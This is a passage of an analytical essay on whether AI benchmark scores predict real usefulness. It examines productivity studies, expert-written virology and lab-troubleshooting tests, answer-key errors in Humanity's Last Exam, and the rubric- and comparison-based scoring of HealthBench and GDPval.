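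### From benchmarks to applied tasks

Zhu acknowledges that all the study's data are scores from the same leaderboard. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, went slightly further by asking whether four popular tests of common sense predict how well models handle eight applied tasks that require it. One of the four, WinoGrande, tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous word such as "it" refers to. The applied tasks include recognising sarcasm, understanding indirect requests and keeping track of what a character in a story wrongly believes.

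The study tested 23 open models from six families. Commonsense scores consistently predicted performance on only two of the eight applied tasks, one about false beliefs and one about whether the physical events in a short story make sense. Models that did better on the commonsense tests sometimes did worse at working out what a speaker was implying. On average, a model's rank differed by six places between a commonsense test and an applied task, and usually about one model was in the top three on both.

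After the researchers controlled for model size, model family and scores on three unrelated benchmarks, none of the correlations was statistically significant. With only 23 models, this is weak evidence that the commonsense tests add nothing. In a separate analysis, adding commonsense scores did improve predictions of performance on the same two tasks for model families left out of the fitting.

These models ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, so similarity among them is unlikely to explain the weak results. Noise may explain some of them. One applied task had only 31 items, so a score near 50% has a standard error of nine percentage points, which can hide a real relationship.

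Gevers and Daelemans also tried versions of the four commonsense tests with bad questions removed or reworded, but these did not predict performance on the applied tasks any better. WinoGrande's original version correlated with the false-belief task at 0.88, and its reworded version at only 0.35. Fixing a test's faults can make clearer what its score means without necessarily making the score a better predictor.

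The applied tasks were also multiple-choice tests with no user involved. If commonsense scores do not reliably predict results on these tasks, there is little reason to assume they predict how well a model will help someone at work.

### What people get done

Few studies relate differences between models to what people achieve with them. A score might show how fast models are becoming more useful, which of two models will help more, or how much someone will get done with a particular model. It can show one of these without showing another.

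#### The trend over time

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) gave 300 professional translators 1,800 tasks to do with one of 13 language models or with none. The study compared models by training computation instead of benchmark scores, but Ho and colleagues found that the two rise together. With a model trained using ten times as much computation, translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as the others.

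Merali (2025), also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, extended the experiment to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. They did tasks that took about 26 minutes, such as revising a financial report or analysing an experiment, again with one of 13 models or none. Experienced professionals graded the work from 0 to 7. Participants earned $15 per task, or $30 if the grade was 5 or more.

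People took about 8% less time per task for each year later that their model was released. Part of this reduction may come from having any model, rather than a newer one, because the analysis treats people without a model as if they had one from November 2022. The reduction was 10.7% a year on writing and analysis tasks. It was 4.8% on tasks that involved other software, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the models in the experiment had little access to such software.

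Productivity therefore rose with test scores in both experiments. But the size of the gain on tests is a poor guide to the size of the gain at work. Ho and colleagues estimate that the leading models of the period gained 0.55 units of capability a year, enough to make the tasks they could complete alone about 7.6 times longer. Merali's professionals finished their tasks 8% sooner. The tasks and tools differed, but nobody could have worked out the 8% from the gain in capability.

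#### Which model helps more

Programmers in the study by Mozannar and colleagues got more done with models that scored much higher on benchmarks. Smaller differences are harder to detect.

The best recent evidence comes from a natural experiment in June 2026, when a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored 11 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 of these developers on GitHub and compared them with 8,908 others who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The share of code changes merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 (95% interval −1.4 to 4.3).

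Hua also looked at developers who switched to a newer Claude model during 2026. The new models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-bench Pro, but the share of changes merged moved by −0.9 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 0.2.

The share of changes merged had little room to rise, because it was already about 95% before the upgrades. In a sample that Hua checked, 95% of the changes had been merged by the developers who wrote them, usually without anyone else's approval. The number of changes merged per week is a better measure because it has no ceiling. After the upgrades, it rose by 2.4% relative to developers who didn't switch (interval −4.9% to 10.2%). That interval includes a 10% gain, which would matter a great deal to a software company, so the paper's title overstates the result. The weekly count may also miss an improvement if developers give a better model harder work, because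 it counts hard and easy changes equally.

Buyers seem to prefer models with higher scores. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* relates demand for 93 model versions to their capability, and the two indices it compares give similar results. Buyers may prefer higher-scoring models because they are more useful, or just because they rank higher on leaderboards.

#### How much someone will get done

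Merali's 2025 experiment also shows that a model's own performance can differ greatly from that of the people using it. Graders marked writing and analysis tasks that the models had done alone. Each tenfold increase in training computation raised the grade by about half a point, and the strongest models averaged more than 6 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for people working without a model.

People with a model averaged about 4.3, whichever model they had. They improved on the weakest models, which scored 3.3 to 3.7 alone, but did worse than the strongest models would have done alone. Merali suggests that people stop once the work seems good enough. That is a little surprising when a grade of 5 would have doubled their pay, so some of them probably couldn't tell that the model's draft was better than their own version. The translators' grades rose with better models, so this limit may not apply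 to every kind of work.

In this experiment, guessing 4.3 every time would have predicted users' grades better than using the grade the model earned on its own.

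## How domain experts write harder questions

Some test designers have tried to make scores more useful by having specialists write the questions from experience and check one another's work. The tests still use fixed questions and an answer key. This approach has gone furthest in biology, because governments and AI companies want to know whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, and a textbook quiz is poor evidence about that.

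### The Virology Capabilities Test

Researchers from SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, MIT and a Brazilian university released the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), PhD-level virologists, including some doctoral candidates, wrote and peer-reviewed the test's 322 questions. The questions cover isolating viruses, modifying their genes, growing tissue and working out why an experiment failed. The designers left out general molecular biology and anything openly hazardous.

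TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks scores on the test, says the questions should cover knowledge that matters for competent laboratory work, is hard to find by searching the web, and has passed expert review. Troubleshooting suits these aims well because published protocols explain how an experiment should go, but people mostly learn how it goes wrong by doing it, and they rarely publish their failures.

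Answers that are hard to look up are also hard to check. A careful non-specialist can check an ordinary exam key against a textbook, but for much of the VCT, only another virologist who has done similar work can tell whether the key is right. The test therefore depends heavily on its reviewers.

Each question describes a laboratory situation in detail, often with an image, and then lists four to ten statements. An invented, harmless example might describe a student who tries to grow baker's yeast overnight. It would give the temperature, the broth recipe and the age of the yeast, and mention that the student added the yeast to broth straight from the steriliser. In the morning, the broth is still clear. The statements might include "the heat killed the yeast" and "the yeast needed more time". A model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

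This rule makes lucky guesses rare, but it also makes small differences in knowledge look large. Suppose every question has seven statements and a model judges each one independently. It has to judge about 81% of the statements correctly to score 22%, and about 89% to score 44%. The second score is twice the first, but it takes only a little over half as many mistakes. These figures are rough because real errors cluster on the hard questions. The strict rule is still defensible for laboratory advice, because one bad instruction among seven can ruin an experiment.

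### Comparing models with specialists

The designers gave the test to 36 virologists to provide an expert baseline for the models' scores. A virologist who studies herpes may know little about influenza, so the designers tested people in their self-declared areas of expertise, as TIME reported. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues, according to Zhang et al., whose team included several of the test's designers.

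The virologists averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. The finding that o3 did better than 94% of virologists also comes from this test. The designers compared o3 with each virologist on the questions that person had answered. When the test came out, all but one of the leading models did better than the experts, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*.

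The same happened with other biology tests. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) describes work by Justen (2025), who tested 27 models on eight biology benchmarks and found that several matched or beat experts on the biology questions in GPQA and WMDP. Justen also found that the best score on the VCT's text-only questions more than quadrupled between late 2022 and April 2025.

Scores have since risen steadily but more slowly. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% when SecureBio tested it in April 2026, higher than any of the experts. GPT-6 Astra reached 55.8% in September, 12 points above o3's score 17 months earlier. Models that anyone can download are not far behind. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives scores on the 107 text-only questions in a revised version of the test, on which experts average 21.1%. GLM-5.2 scored 56.4% and Reflection's own model, Beam,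 scored 52%.

"Better than every expert" is a weaker result than it sounds. If none of 36 specialists beats a model, as many as 8% of similar specialists might still beat it, at the usual 95% confidence level. Some experts also answer very few questions, because they are given only those in their own field, and this makes their scores less reliable. On World-Class Biology, another SecureBio test, GPT-5.5 beat every expert except one, who had answered only two questions.

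The ban on asking colleagues also matters, because a virologist with a failed experiment would normally ask someone. The baseline measures what one specialist can do alone in half an hour, and a laboratory might do much better with a day and a few phone calls.

Keeping AI out of these baselines takes some effort, but without checks they might partly measure how well experts copy from a chatbot. For *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks done by writing code, researchers recruited biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience and checked their résumés. They paid $200 for each finished task and allowed up to five hours. To detect AI use, they took screenshots while people worked and compared the submissions with answers from AI models.

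### LAB-Bench and TroubleshootingBench

LAB-Bench covers more of a researcher's daily work than the VCT. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, released it in 2024. The multiple-choice questions involve finding facts in papers, reading figures and tables, navigating databases, handling DNA sequences and planning how to join pieces of DNA. In one part, ProtocolQA, the question writers put a serious mistake into a published protocol, describe the bad result and ask how to fix the procedure.

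OpenAI rewrote 108 of the ProtocolQA questions so that the model has to write its own answer. This removes the help that answer options give, but the protocols are published, so a model may have seen them in training.

OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench to avoid that. It asked scientists with PhDs to write down protocols they had personally used in the lab, including the equipment and exact steps. Anyone who started from a published protocol had to change several steps significantly. The scientists wrote three questions for each protocol by introducing a realistic mistake, such as poor technique when breaking up a sample, and describing how the experiment failed. Independent experts reviewed the questions, and the final set contains 156, based on 52 protocols.

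OpenAI runs these tests alongside the VCT and an unpublished set of 60 questions on tacit knowledge. It compares each score with an expert threshold, which for most of the tests is the 80th percentile of expert scores.

| Test | Answer format | Experts tested | Expert threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, counting refusals as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Select all true statements | 36 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
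| ProtocolQA, rewritten | Written | 19 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Written | 12 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| Tacit knowledge set | One of four options | – | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

Astra scores above the experts' threshold on TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished protocols, and below it on ProtocolQA, which uses published ones. This is mostly because the threshold is almost 18 points lower on TroubleshootingBench. Astra's score is only seven points higher there, so the results don't show that it is much better at unpublished protocols.

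People may know common protocols better than a stranger's private version. The choice of experts may also matter. The VCT matched experts to questions in their own fields, but OpenAI does not mention doing so with its 12 experts, although TroubleshootingBench covers virology, genetics, microbiology and protein engineering. With 12 people, the 80th percentile also depends on the scores of two or three of them.

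The 80% threshold on the tacit knowledge set is a consensus score, based on the experts' most common answer to each question. A group's most common answer is usually better than a typical member's, so this threshold is probably higher than one based on a typical expert's score.

Refusals make the tacit knowledge result hard to interpret. OpenAI counts a refusal as a right answer to avoid underestimating the model. Astra refused, or gave only a partial safe reply, on about 16 of the 60 questions. Its true ability therefore lies between 63% and 90%, a range that includes the threshold. If it had done as well on those 16 as on the rest, it would have scored about 86%.

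OpenAI thinks TroubleshootingBench may be close to saturation and is considering retiring it. That is surprising, because the best estimate of the model's score is between 48% and 63%. It would make sense if even a very capable model could not be expected to match the answers to many of the remaining questions. An outside audit of the answer key could settle this, but OpenAI would have to share the questions.

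Developers have often reported too little about such tests for readers to judge the results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM reporting standard. For its best-documented biology or chemistry test, Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro fully or partly met at most five of 19 criteria, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23. One of Google's tests used a version of SecureBio's virology questions with one right option each, so its scores can't be compared with scores on the select-all version.

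### When the experts are wrong

Experts wrote questions for Humanity's Last Exam faster than anyone could check them. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed to its 2,500 questions, according to the University of Sydney (2026). One question is how many paired tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird supports.

In July 2025 FutureHouse audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It used its own AI agent to search the literature and had independent experts review the results. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 29% of the official answers. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, adds that the literature supported about half of the answers and that the other 20% or so depended on how one read the question.

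One disputed question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element that physicists first made that year. They have made only a few atoms of it, all of which decayed almost at once. Chemists expect that in bulk it would be solid and more reactive than a noble gas should be.

The way the organisers chose questions probably explains much of the error rate. They accepted a question only if the leading models of the time got it wrong, and a model will nearly always get a question "wrong" if the official answer is mistaken. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have mistaken official answers, and models can answer 90% of the other 950. The filter removes 855 sound questions and keeps 95. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, so an error rate of 5% among the submissions becomes about 34% in the finished test.

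Reviewers had little chance to catch these mistakes. They spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

The exam's organisers responded by having experts review the questions in these subjects again. They put the disagreement rate at 18% and added this figure to their paper. They also reported that the rate would rise to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result, if one dissenting expert were enough to count a question as disputed. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must object before an answer counts as wrong.

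I would not treat all of FutureHouse's contradictions as errors, because a specialist may know that a published claim is false. This is most likely for questions at the edge of a field. But even the organisers' 18% is a serious problem for comparing models near the top. If all of those official answers were wrong, a perfect chemist would score 82%. FutureHouse has since released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks.

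The VCT's designers wanted questions that were hard for people without laboratory experience, a criterion that does not favour questions with wrong answer keys in the same way. Its reviewers were also specialists in the field. However, nobody seems to have published an independent audit of the answer key. The best models still miss almost half of the questions, and errors in the key may account for some of those misses.

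### What expert-written questions leave out

There is good evidence that expert authorship achieved what the VCT's designers most wanted. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with only the internet scored far below the experts, although the novices had much more time. For these questions, searching the web is clearly a poor substitute for training in virology, so the VCT, unlike most benchmarks, has been shown to measure something that virologists have and other people lack.

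The score may not measure the same thing in a model as in a human expert. A virologist who can explain a failed experiment on paper has usually run many experiments, and so probably also has practical skills the test doesn't measure, such as steady hands and a trained eye. A model can learn the explanations from text without having those skills.

As with most test questions, the writer has already picked out the relevant facts. In the yeast example, a novice would be more likely to write "my yeast didn't grow, what did I do wrong?" and leave out the hot broth, because someone who knew the heat mattered wouldn't have made the mistake. The list of statements also helps by suggesting what might have gone wrong. TroubleshootingBench requires a written answer, which removes those suggestions but keeps the expert's description of the problem.

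People who run these tests usually acknowledge their limits. The *Beam Model Technical Report* states that the VCT does not directly assess laboratory work or how much a model improves a user's performance. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. SecureBio's biologists also worked with a version without safeguards and found it a real help to experts, but it still needed human input because its judgement and perspective were limited. Active Site chose models for its laboratory trial partly for their high VCT scores, but the models did not significantly improve novices' success.

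Expert-written tests may well predict real results better than ordinary ones, but nobody seems to have compared them. The most direct way would be to score a dozen models on both the VCT and an ordinary biology exam, randomly assign a group of novices to each model, and see which score better predicts how the novices do at harmless laboratory tasks. The VCT would also have to predict this better than the models' general ability does, since most test scores rise together. Such a trial would be very expensive, since even Active Site's, with only two groups, was too small to give a clear answer.

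Cheaper studies could provide part of the answer:

- Researchers could give the VCT to laboratory staff and then watch them troubleshoot real experiments. If the high scorers did no better at the bench, it would be hard to argue that a high score means much for a model.
- They could compare topics within one trial. A model that does better on questions about joining DNA than on questions about keeping cells alive should help people more with the DNA. In Active Site's trial, models seem to have helped with the cells and not with the DNA, though two tasks are too few to settle anything.
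- They could rewrite the questions using the messages that novices really sent to models in earlier trials. If models still beat experts when both start from a novice's vague description, the scores would be much better evidence of what a novice could get from them.

Existing scores weakly suggest that specialised tests add some information. Among the 13 downloadable models in Reflection's comparison, Beam came first on SecureBio's test about human pathogens and tied for third on the VCT, but came eighth on its test of general molecular biology. If all three tests measured a single ability, we would expect Beam to rank about the same on each. However, several of the gaps were only a few points. These tests also count refusals as wrong answers, so a model that refuses more often could rank lower without knowing any less.

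## How domain experts turn real work into tests

Virologists who wrote questions for the VCT had to give each one a fixed answer. Other test designers ask practitioners for tasks from their own jobs, such as advising a worried parent or preparing a budget, and have the model write the whole reply or document. Nobody can list every good answer to such a task in advance, so someone has to judge the result. Graders usually check it against written criteria, called a rubric, or compare it with a practitioner's work. For Cognition's FrontierCode, maintainers similarly decide which flaws in the code should block a patch.

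### Scoring an answer with a rubric

A rubric lists what a good answer should contain and which mistakes it should avoid, with points for each. In an invented example, a parent writes that a toddler has had a fever since yesterday and asks what to do.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks whether the child is drinking normally | +3 | Yes | No |
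| Explains how to keep the child comfortable | +2 | Yes | No |
| Recommends aspirin, which can be dangerous for children | −4 | Yes | No |

The score is the points earned divided by the total of the positive points. Answer A gets (5 + 3 + 2 − 4)/10, or 60%, and Answer B gets 5/10, or 50%, so the answer with the dangerous advice scores higher. If the penalty for recommending aspirin were 6 points instead of 4, A would fall to 40% and B would score higher.

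Adding more criteria can reverse the result again, because a fixed penalty matters less as the list of helpful details grows. Suppose the rubric's author keeps the 6-point penalty but adds three more useful details worth 2 points each, and only A mentions them. A now gets 10 of 16 points (63%) and B gets 5 of 16 (31%).

Criteria within a task can depend heavily on one another, so a test with 400 criteria contains much less information than one with 400 separate questions. In Reilly and colleagues' LabBench study of laboratory decisions, each task has 20 to 22 criteria, and the score is the share that the model meets. On a task about choosing the next two experiments, a hint about which one to rank first raised the number of criteria met from 4 to 15 out of 20. By contrast, on a task about preparing DNA for sequencing, GPT-6 Astra chose the wrong laboratory settings, and a one-sentence hint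 that led it to the right ones raised its score only from 35% to 40%.

Partial credit also leaves open how good an answer has to be before it is useful. LifeSciBench, a set of 750 research tasks written by life scientists, counts a task as passed if the answer earns at least 70% of the points (OpenAI, *Introducing LifeSciBench*, 2026). Liu, Ho and colleagues report in *LifeSciBench* that one model earned 57.6% of the points but passed only 36.1% of the tasks. A scientist who can easily finish a half-right analysis may care more about the share of points, while one who needs to rely on the result may care more about the pass rate.

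### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, uses rubrics to grade models' answers in 5,000 conversations about health. It involved 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria, nearly ten per conversation, covering accuracy, completeness, communication, use of context and whether the model followed instructions. A language model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria each answer meets.

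The choice of criteria has a large effect on how far apart the models appear. OpenAI published these scores in 2025 for the full test, for a harder subset of 1,000 conversations, and for a version that uses only criteria validated by at least two physicians:

| Model | Full test | Hard subset | Validated criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% |
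| gpt-oss-120b | 57.6% | 30.0% | 90.0% |

GPT-4o trails o3 by 28 points on the full test but by only four on the validated criteria. It scored zero on the hard subset, but it may still have given some good advice there, because penalties can cancel out the points for good advice.

HealthBench also compared models with doctors. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, doctors working alone scored lowest in the first comparison in September 2024, though they could improve the models' answers by editing them. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 were outscoring doctors. But doctors don't normally treat people by writing long chat messages, and a rubric with ten criteria rewards replies that cover many points. The scores are therefore stronger evidence that models write thorough replies than that they practise medicine better than doctors.

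Averages also hide bad answers. When a model answers the same question several times and only the worst reply counts, its score falls by about a third. Models also remain unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information. Asking matters because patients often leave out symptoms, as they did in the trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues. Unlike a multiple-choice medical exam, HealthBench can give a model credit for asking about them. But no patient replies, so it doesn't test what the model would do with the answer.

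A successor from April 2026, HealthBench Professional, uses real conversations between clinicians and chatbots. At least three physicians judged every example over three rounds of review, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a slide presentation for health workers. This fixes one problem with content validity, because clinicians actually asked the questions, but the conversations may still leave out tasks for which clinicians don't yet use AI.

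### GDPval

GDPval, which OpenAI released in autumn 2025, compares a model's work with a professional's instead of using rubrics. To build it, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (*GDPval*, 2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total pay, provided that at least 60% of the work was digital, which gave 44 occupations in total.

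They then recruited people in those occupations, who had 14 years of experience on average, to write tasks based on work they had done. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and the professional's finished product, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. Other experts reviewed each of the 1,320 tasks five times on average, and 220 of the tasks are public.

For the public tasks, professionals from the same occupation saw the request and ranked at least two finished products without being told who made them. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Every model did each task three times, and three people graded each attempt, which gives nine comparisons for each model on each task.

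Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models tested in October 2025. Graders rated its work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. That figure includes ties, so the model won less than 47.6% of the comparisons and lost 52.4%.

Graders who compare two pieces of work also give some qualities more weight than others, but they don't write the weights down. Claude did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Graders preferred Claude's work overall, but the overall figure doesn't show how much neat formatting made up for wrong numbers. The graders may also have guessed which work came from a model, because OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

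The way GPT-5 was prompted also affected its results. More than half of its PDF files contained stray black squares. An instruction to check its work, partly by looking at images of the pages, removed them. Together with other prompt changes, this instruction raised the share of comparisons GPT-5 won by five percentage points. A company that gave its staff the same model without such a prompt would have got visibly worse documents.

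Developers have since replaced all of these models. More recent results often come as Elo ratings, including those on the leaderboard that Zhu analysed. These ratings summarise many pairwise comparisons, so they can show which of two models usually does better, but by themselves they don't show how often either one matches a professional.

### BioBasicsBench

Researchers choose their clearest images for publication, so tests based on published science are biased toward clean data. OpenAI built BioBasicsBench, released in November 2026, to include the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting results that laboratory staff see every day. It worked with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes, to turn real experiments into 100 tasks, according to DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026). The model gets raw data, such as instrument readings and photographs of bacterial colonies, and has to interpret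 it, spot errors and decide whether there is enough evidence for a conclusion.

GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points on average when allowed to reason at length, compared with 43.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that the higher score doesn't mean the model can make reliable judgements in a laboratory. Astra still has trouble reading images, checking controls and considering the experiment's context.

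One task shows why raw data make a better test. GPT-6 Astra had to use an image of DNA bands to choose a bacterial colony. It correctly identified two patterns of bands but mixed up what they meant, so it chose the wrong colony. Describing the bands in words would have removed the step of finding the patterns, and asking only for the number of patterns would have missed the mistake. Partial credit for identifying the patterns would be reasonable, but a laboratory that used the answer would still have grown the wrong bacteria.

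On another task, the model counted colonies on a plate. It missed some and counted empty spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% too high. Errors like these can cancel out. If there were 100 colonies and the model missed 20 but counted 20 empty spots, its total would be right. A grader who checked only the total would give full marks to a model that could not reliably tell a colony from an empty spot.

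### Can a model grade like an expert?

Expert graders are slow and expensive, so many of these tests use a language model instead. Most of the evidence for doing so measures how often the model agrees with human experts. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another, according to The Decoder. On GDPval, two human experts agreed in 71% of comparisons, while OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts in 66%.

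The five-point gap on GDPval sounds small, but a rough calculation makes it look larger. Suppose one of the two products really is better, there are no ties, and each human grader independently picks the better one with probability p. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71

This gives p ≈ 0.82. If the automated grader is right with probability q, it agrees with a human at this rate:

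0.82q + 0.18(1 − q) = 0.66

The answer is q ≈ 0.75. On these assumptions, the automated grader makes about 25 mistakes in 100 comparisons, and a human expert about 18. But in real comparisons, two good accountants may prefer different reports without either being wrong.

Even human errors at this rate can make a weak model look better. If a model's work were truly better than the professional's on 20% of tasks, graders who were right 82% of the time would prefer it in about 31% of comparisons:

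0.20 × 0.82 + 0.80 × 0.18 ≈ 0.31

More comparisons would make this figure more precise, but they wouldn't bring it closer to 20%. The same noise has almost no effect on a model near 50%, but it makes the weaker models look closer to professionals than they are.

Agreement rates also don't show whether a grader favours some models. GPT-4.1 graded HealthBench and was one of the two models that outscored doctors on it. Its score may be accurate, but Hardt warns that models favour their own answers. Doctors could check for this by grading a sample of answers from GPT-4.1, other companies' models and other doctors. If GPT-4.1's grades were too high mainly for its own answers, the comparison with doctors would be unreliable even if overall agreement stayed high.

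Longer answers can also score higher on a rubric because they can meet more criteria. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) describes a test of judgement in computational biology for which the company returned to fixed answers, to avoid this effect and differences between graders. The test still gives models messy data, so a test can have realistic inputs without needing a judge. But fixed answers work only for tasks with a result that someone can specify in advance, which excludes most advice and writing.

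### What realistic tasks still leave out

Work samples have advantages over exam questions. Practitioners choose tasks that their occupation involves, the files include irrelevant details and have gaps, and partly right answers can earn credit. But most of these tests are still static, and the model usually works from a single set of instructions.

Those instructions are often clearer than what a manager would write. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval puts the full context of each task in the prompt, whereas in a real job people have to find out what to work on. An accountant, for example, might spend a morning finding out which version of a spreadsheet is correct, but GDPval supplies the correct version with the request. Models did worse when the researchers removed some of the context. GDPval also excludes tasks that depend on a lot of tacit knowledge, conversations with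 colleagues, personal data or a company's own software.

The typical task is also shorter than the average suggests. Patwardhan and colleagues report an average of seven hours of expert work per task, with a few tasks taking weeks. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a paper on the economic value of AI's energy use, gives a median of 2.34 hours. A few very long tasks could explain the gap because they raise the average much more than the median, but the two papers' time estimates may also differ.

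Task length matters for anyone who wants to turn a GDPval score into time saved. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated savings for an expert who tries the model first and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. In the simplest version, with one attempt, the expected time is:

review time + (1 − chance that the draft is good enough) × time to do the task by hand

Suppose review takes an hour, the chance that the draft is good enough is 47.6%, and the expert does the whole task themselves if it isn't. A seven-hour task would then take an average of 1 + 0.524 × 7 ≈ 4.7 hours, which saves a third of the time. A task of 2.34 hours would take about 2.2 hours, which saves about seven minutes. If review took 75 minutes, the expert would lose time on the shorter task.

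Even this assumes that the expert can tell a good draft from a bad one, and users often got this wrong in the studies of people working with models. GDPval measures one quantity in the formula fairly well, but the others have to be estimated.

### Does realism improve prediction?

A realistic task may look more relevant without being a better predictor. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) provide some of the few direct results on this in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*. To test models cheaply on every occupation in the US government's list, they had a language model play a worker in each occupation and write requests that the worker might make. A second check removed requests that were unrealistic or unanswerable. Another model then judged whether each tested model's response was better or worse than o3-mini's.

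Wan and colleagues built 50-question tests for 43 of GDPval's 44 occupations and used them to predict models' GDPval scores in the same occupation. The occupation tests did at least as well as general benchmarks in most comparisons, and their advantage was statistically significant in seven of nine. Writing the questions cost less than $1,000, while the team estimates that writing GDPval's tasks cost more than $500,000. They acknowledge that GDPval's tasks are of higher quality.

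Matching a test to an occupation seems to help, even when no one from that occupation wrote the questions. However, Wan and colleagues tested only ten models, which ranked in much the same order on most kinds of work. The average rank correlation between two sets of 20 work activities was 0.86. The occupation tests therefore probably predict largely which models are better in general.

Some of the advantage may also come from the grading. In GDPval and the occupation tests, graders choose the better of two responses, while many general benchmarks have an answer key. A model whose style graders like could do well on both without being better at the job. In a related set of tests based on real users' questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b won 35 of the 37 that had a clear winner, but it scored slightly below o3 on HealthBench. It may be very good at everyday work questions, but the judge may also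 have liked how it writes.

*ORQA* (2026) found less agreement. It tests whether a model knows what someone in a given occupation should know, using questions built from authoritative sources about that occupation. Its scores disagreed with GDPval's for nurse practitioners, brokers and lawyers. Some of this is probably noise, because each occupation had few questions. But ORQA tests knowledge of a profession's rules, while GDPval tests the ability to prepare its documents, and one skill need not predict the other perfectly.

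Even a test that predicted GDPval scores perfectly would inherit everything that GDPval leaves out.

#### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on whole projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animation, architecture and game design. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as commissioned work. When the index launched in October 2025, the best AI agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

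In the same month, Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat professionals in 47.6% of comparisons on GDPval. Both figures are too old to describe current models, but the gap between them is still informative. Two groups of researchers tested the same generation of AI on real professional work and had people judge the results, yet one score was about 19 times the other.

The choice of work probably explains more of this large gap than the standard of judgement does, since both tests compare the AI's work with a professional's. The freelance projects are longer and much more often visual, and a client can't use a building plan or an animation with one serious fault. GDPval has more reports and spreadsheets, which suit a language model. Neither score is an estimate of how much professional work AI can do, because each score depends heavily on which work the designers sampled.

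Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests and a third, APEX-Agents, for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*. They expect AI to become more useful in real work as scores on all three rise, but they consider the tasks too self-contained for high scores to show that AI could do a whole job. This is sensible, and it makes the trend in each score more useful than its level.

#### From simulation to instruments

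The strongest evidence on how much realism matters comes from AI Scientists' Last Exam, a non-static test also released in November 2026. Models proposed chemical recipes, automated laboratories mixed them, and the models used the measurements to choose the next recipe. Seven models ran 4,079 real experiments and also did similar tasks in simulation.

DeepTech深科技 reports that GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 out of 100 at finding good recipes in simulation but 16.46 in real laboratories. The other models generally did worse on real equipment too. The researchers also let the equipment drift out of adjustment without telling the models. Gemini, which had scored highest on the real recipe tasks, failed to recover in any of its three attempts, while 12 of the 20 attempts across all models succeeded. Three attempts are too few to rank Gemini, but a test with fixed data could not have revealed this problem,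 because its measurements don't depend on what the model does.

A similar comparison for office work may soon be possible. *Joules-to-GDP* describes GDPWorks, a set of 83 further tasks created by the data company Snorkel AI. The tasks have a median length of four hours and usually include several source files. Each comes with two finished products, one made by an expert alone and one made by an expert with AI. Graders could compare the two blind, as in GDPval, and then check whether a model helps the expert most on the tasks it does well alone.

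## Which decisions a static score can support

A score that predicts users' results badly may still be good enough for choosing between two models. It may also be good enough for a release decision, if the developer only needs to know that the model lacks a certain dangerous ability. Showing that a model is dangerous takes much more evidence, because the evidence has to show what people could do with the model in the real world.

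### Comparing models and watching for jumps

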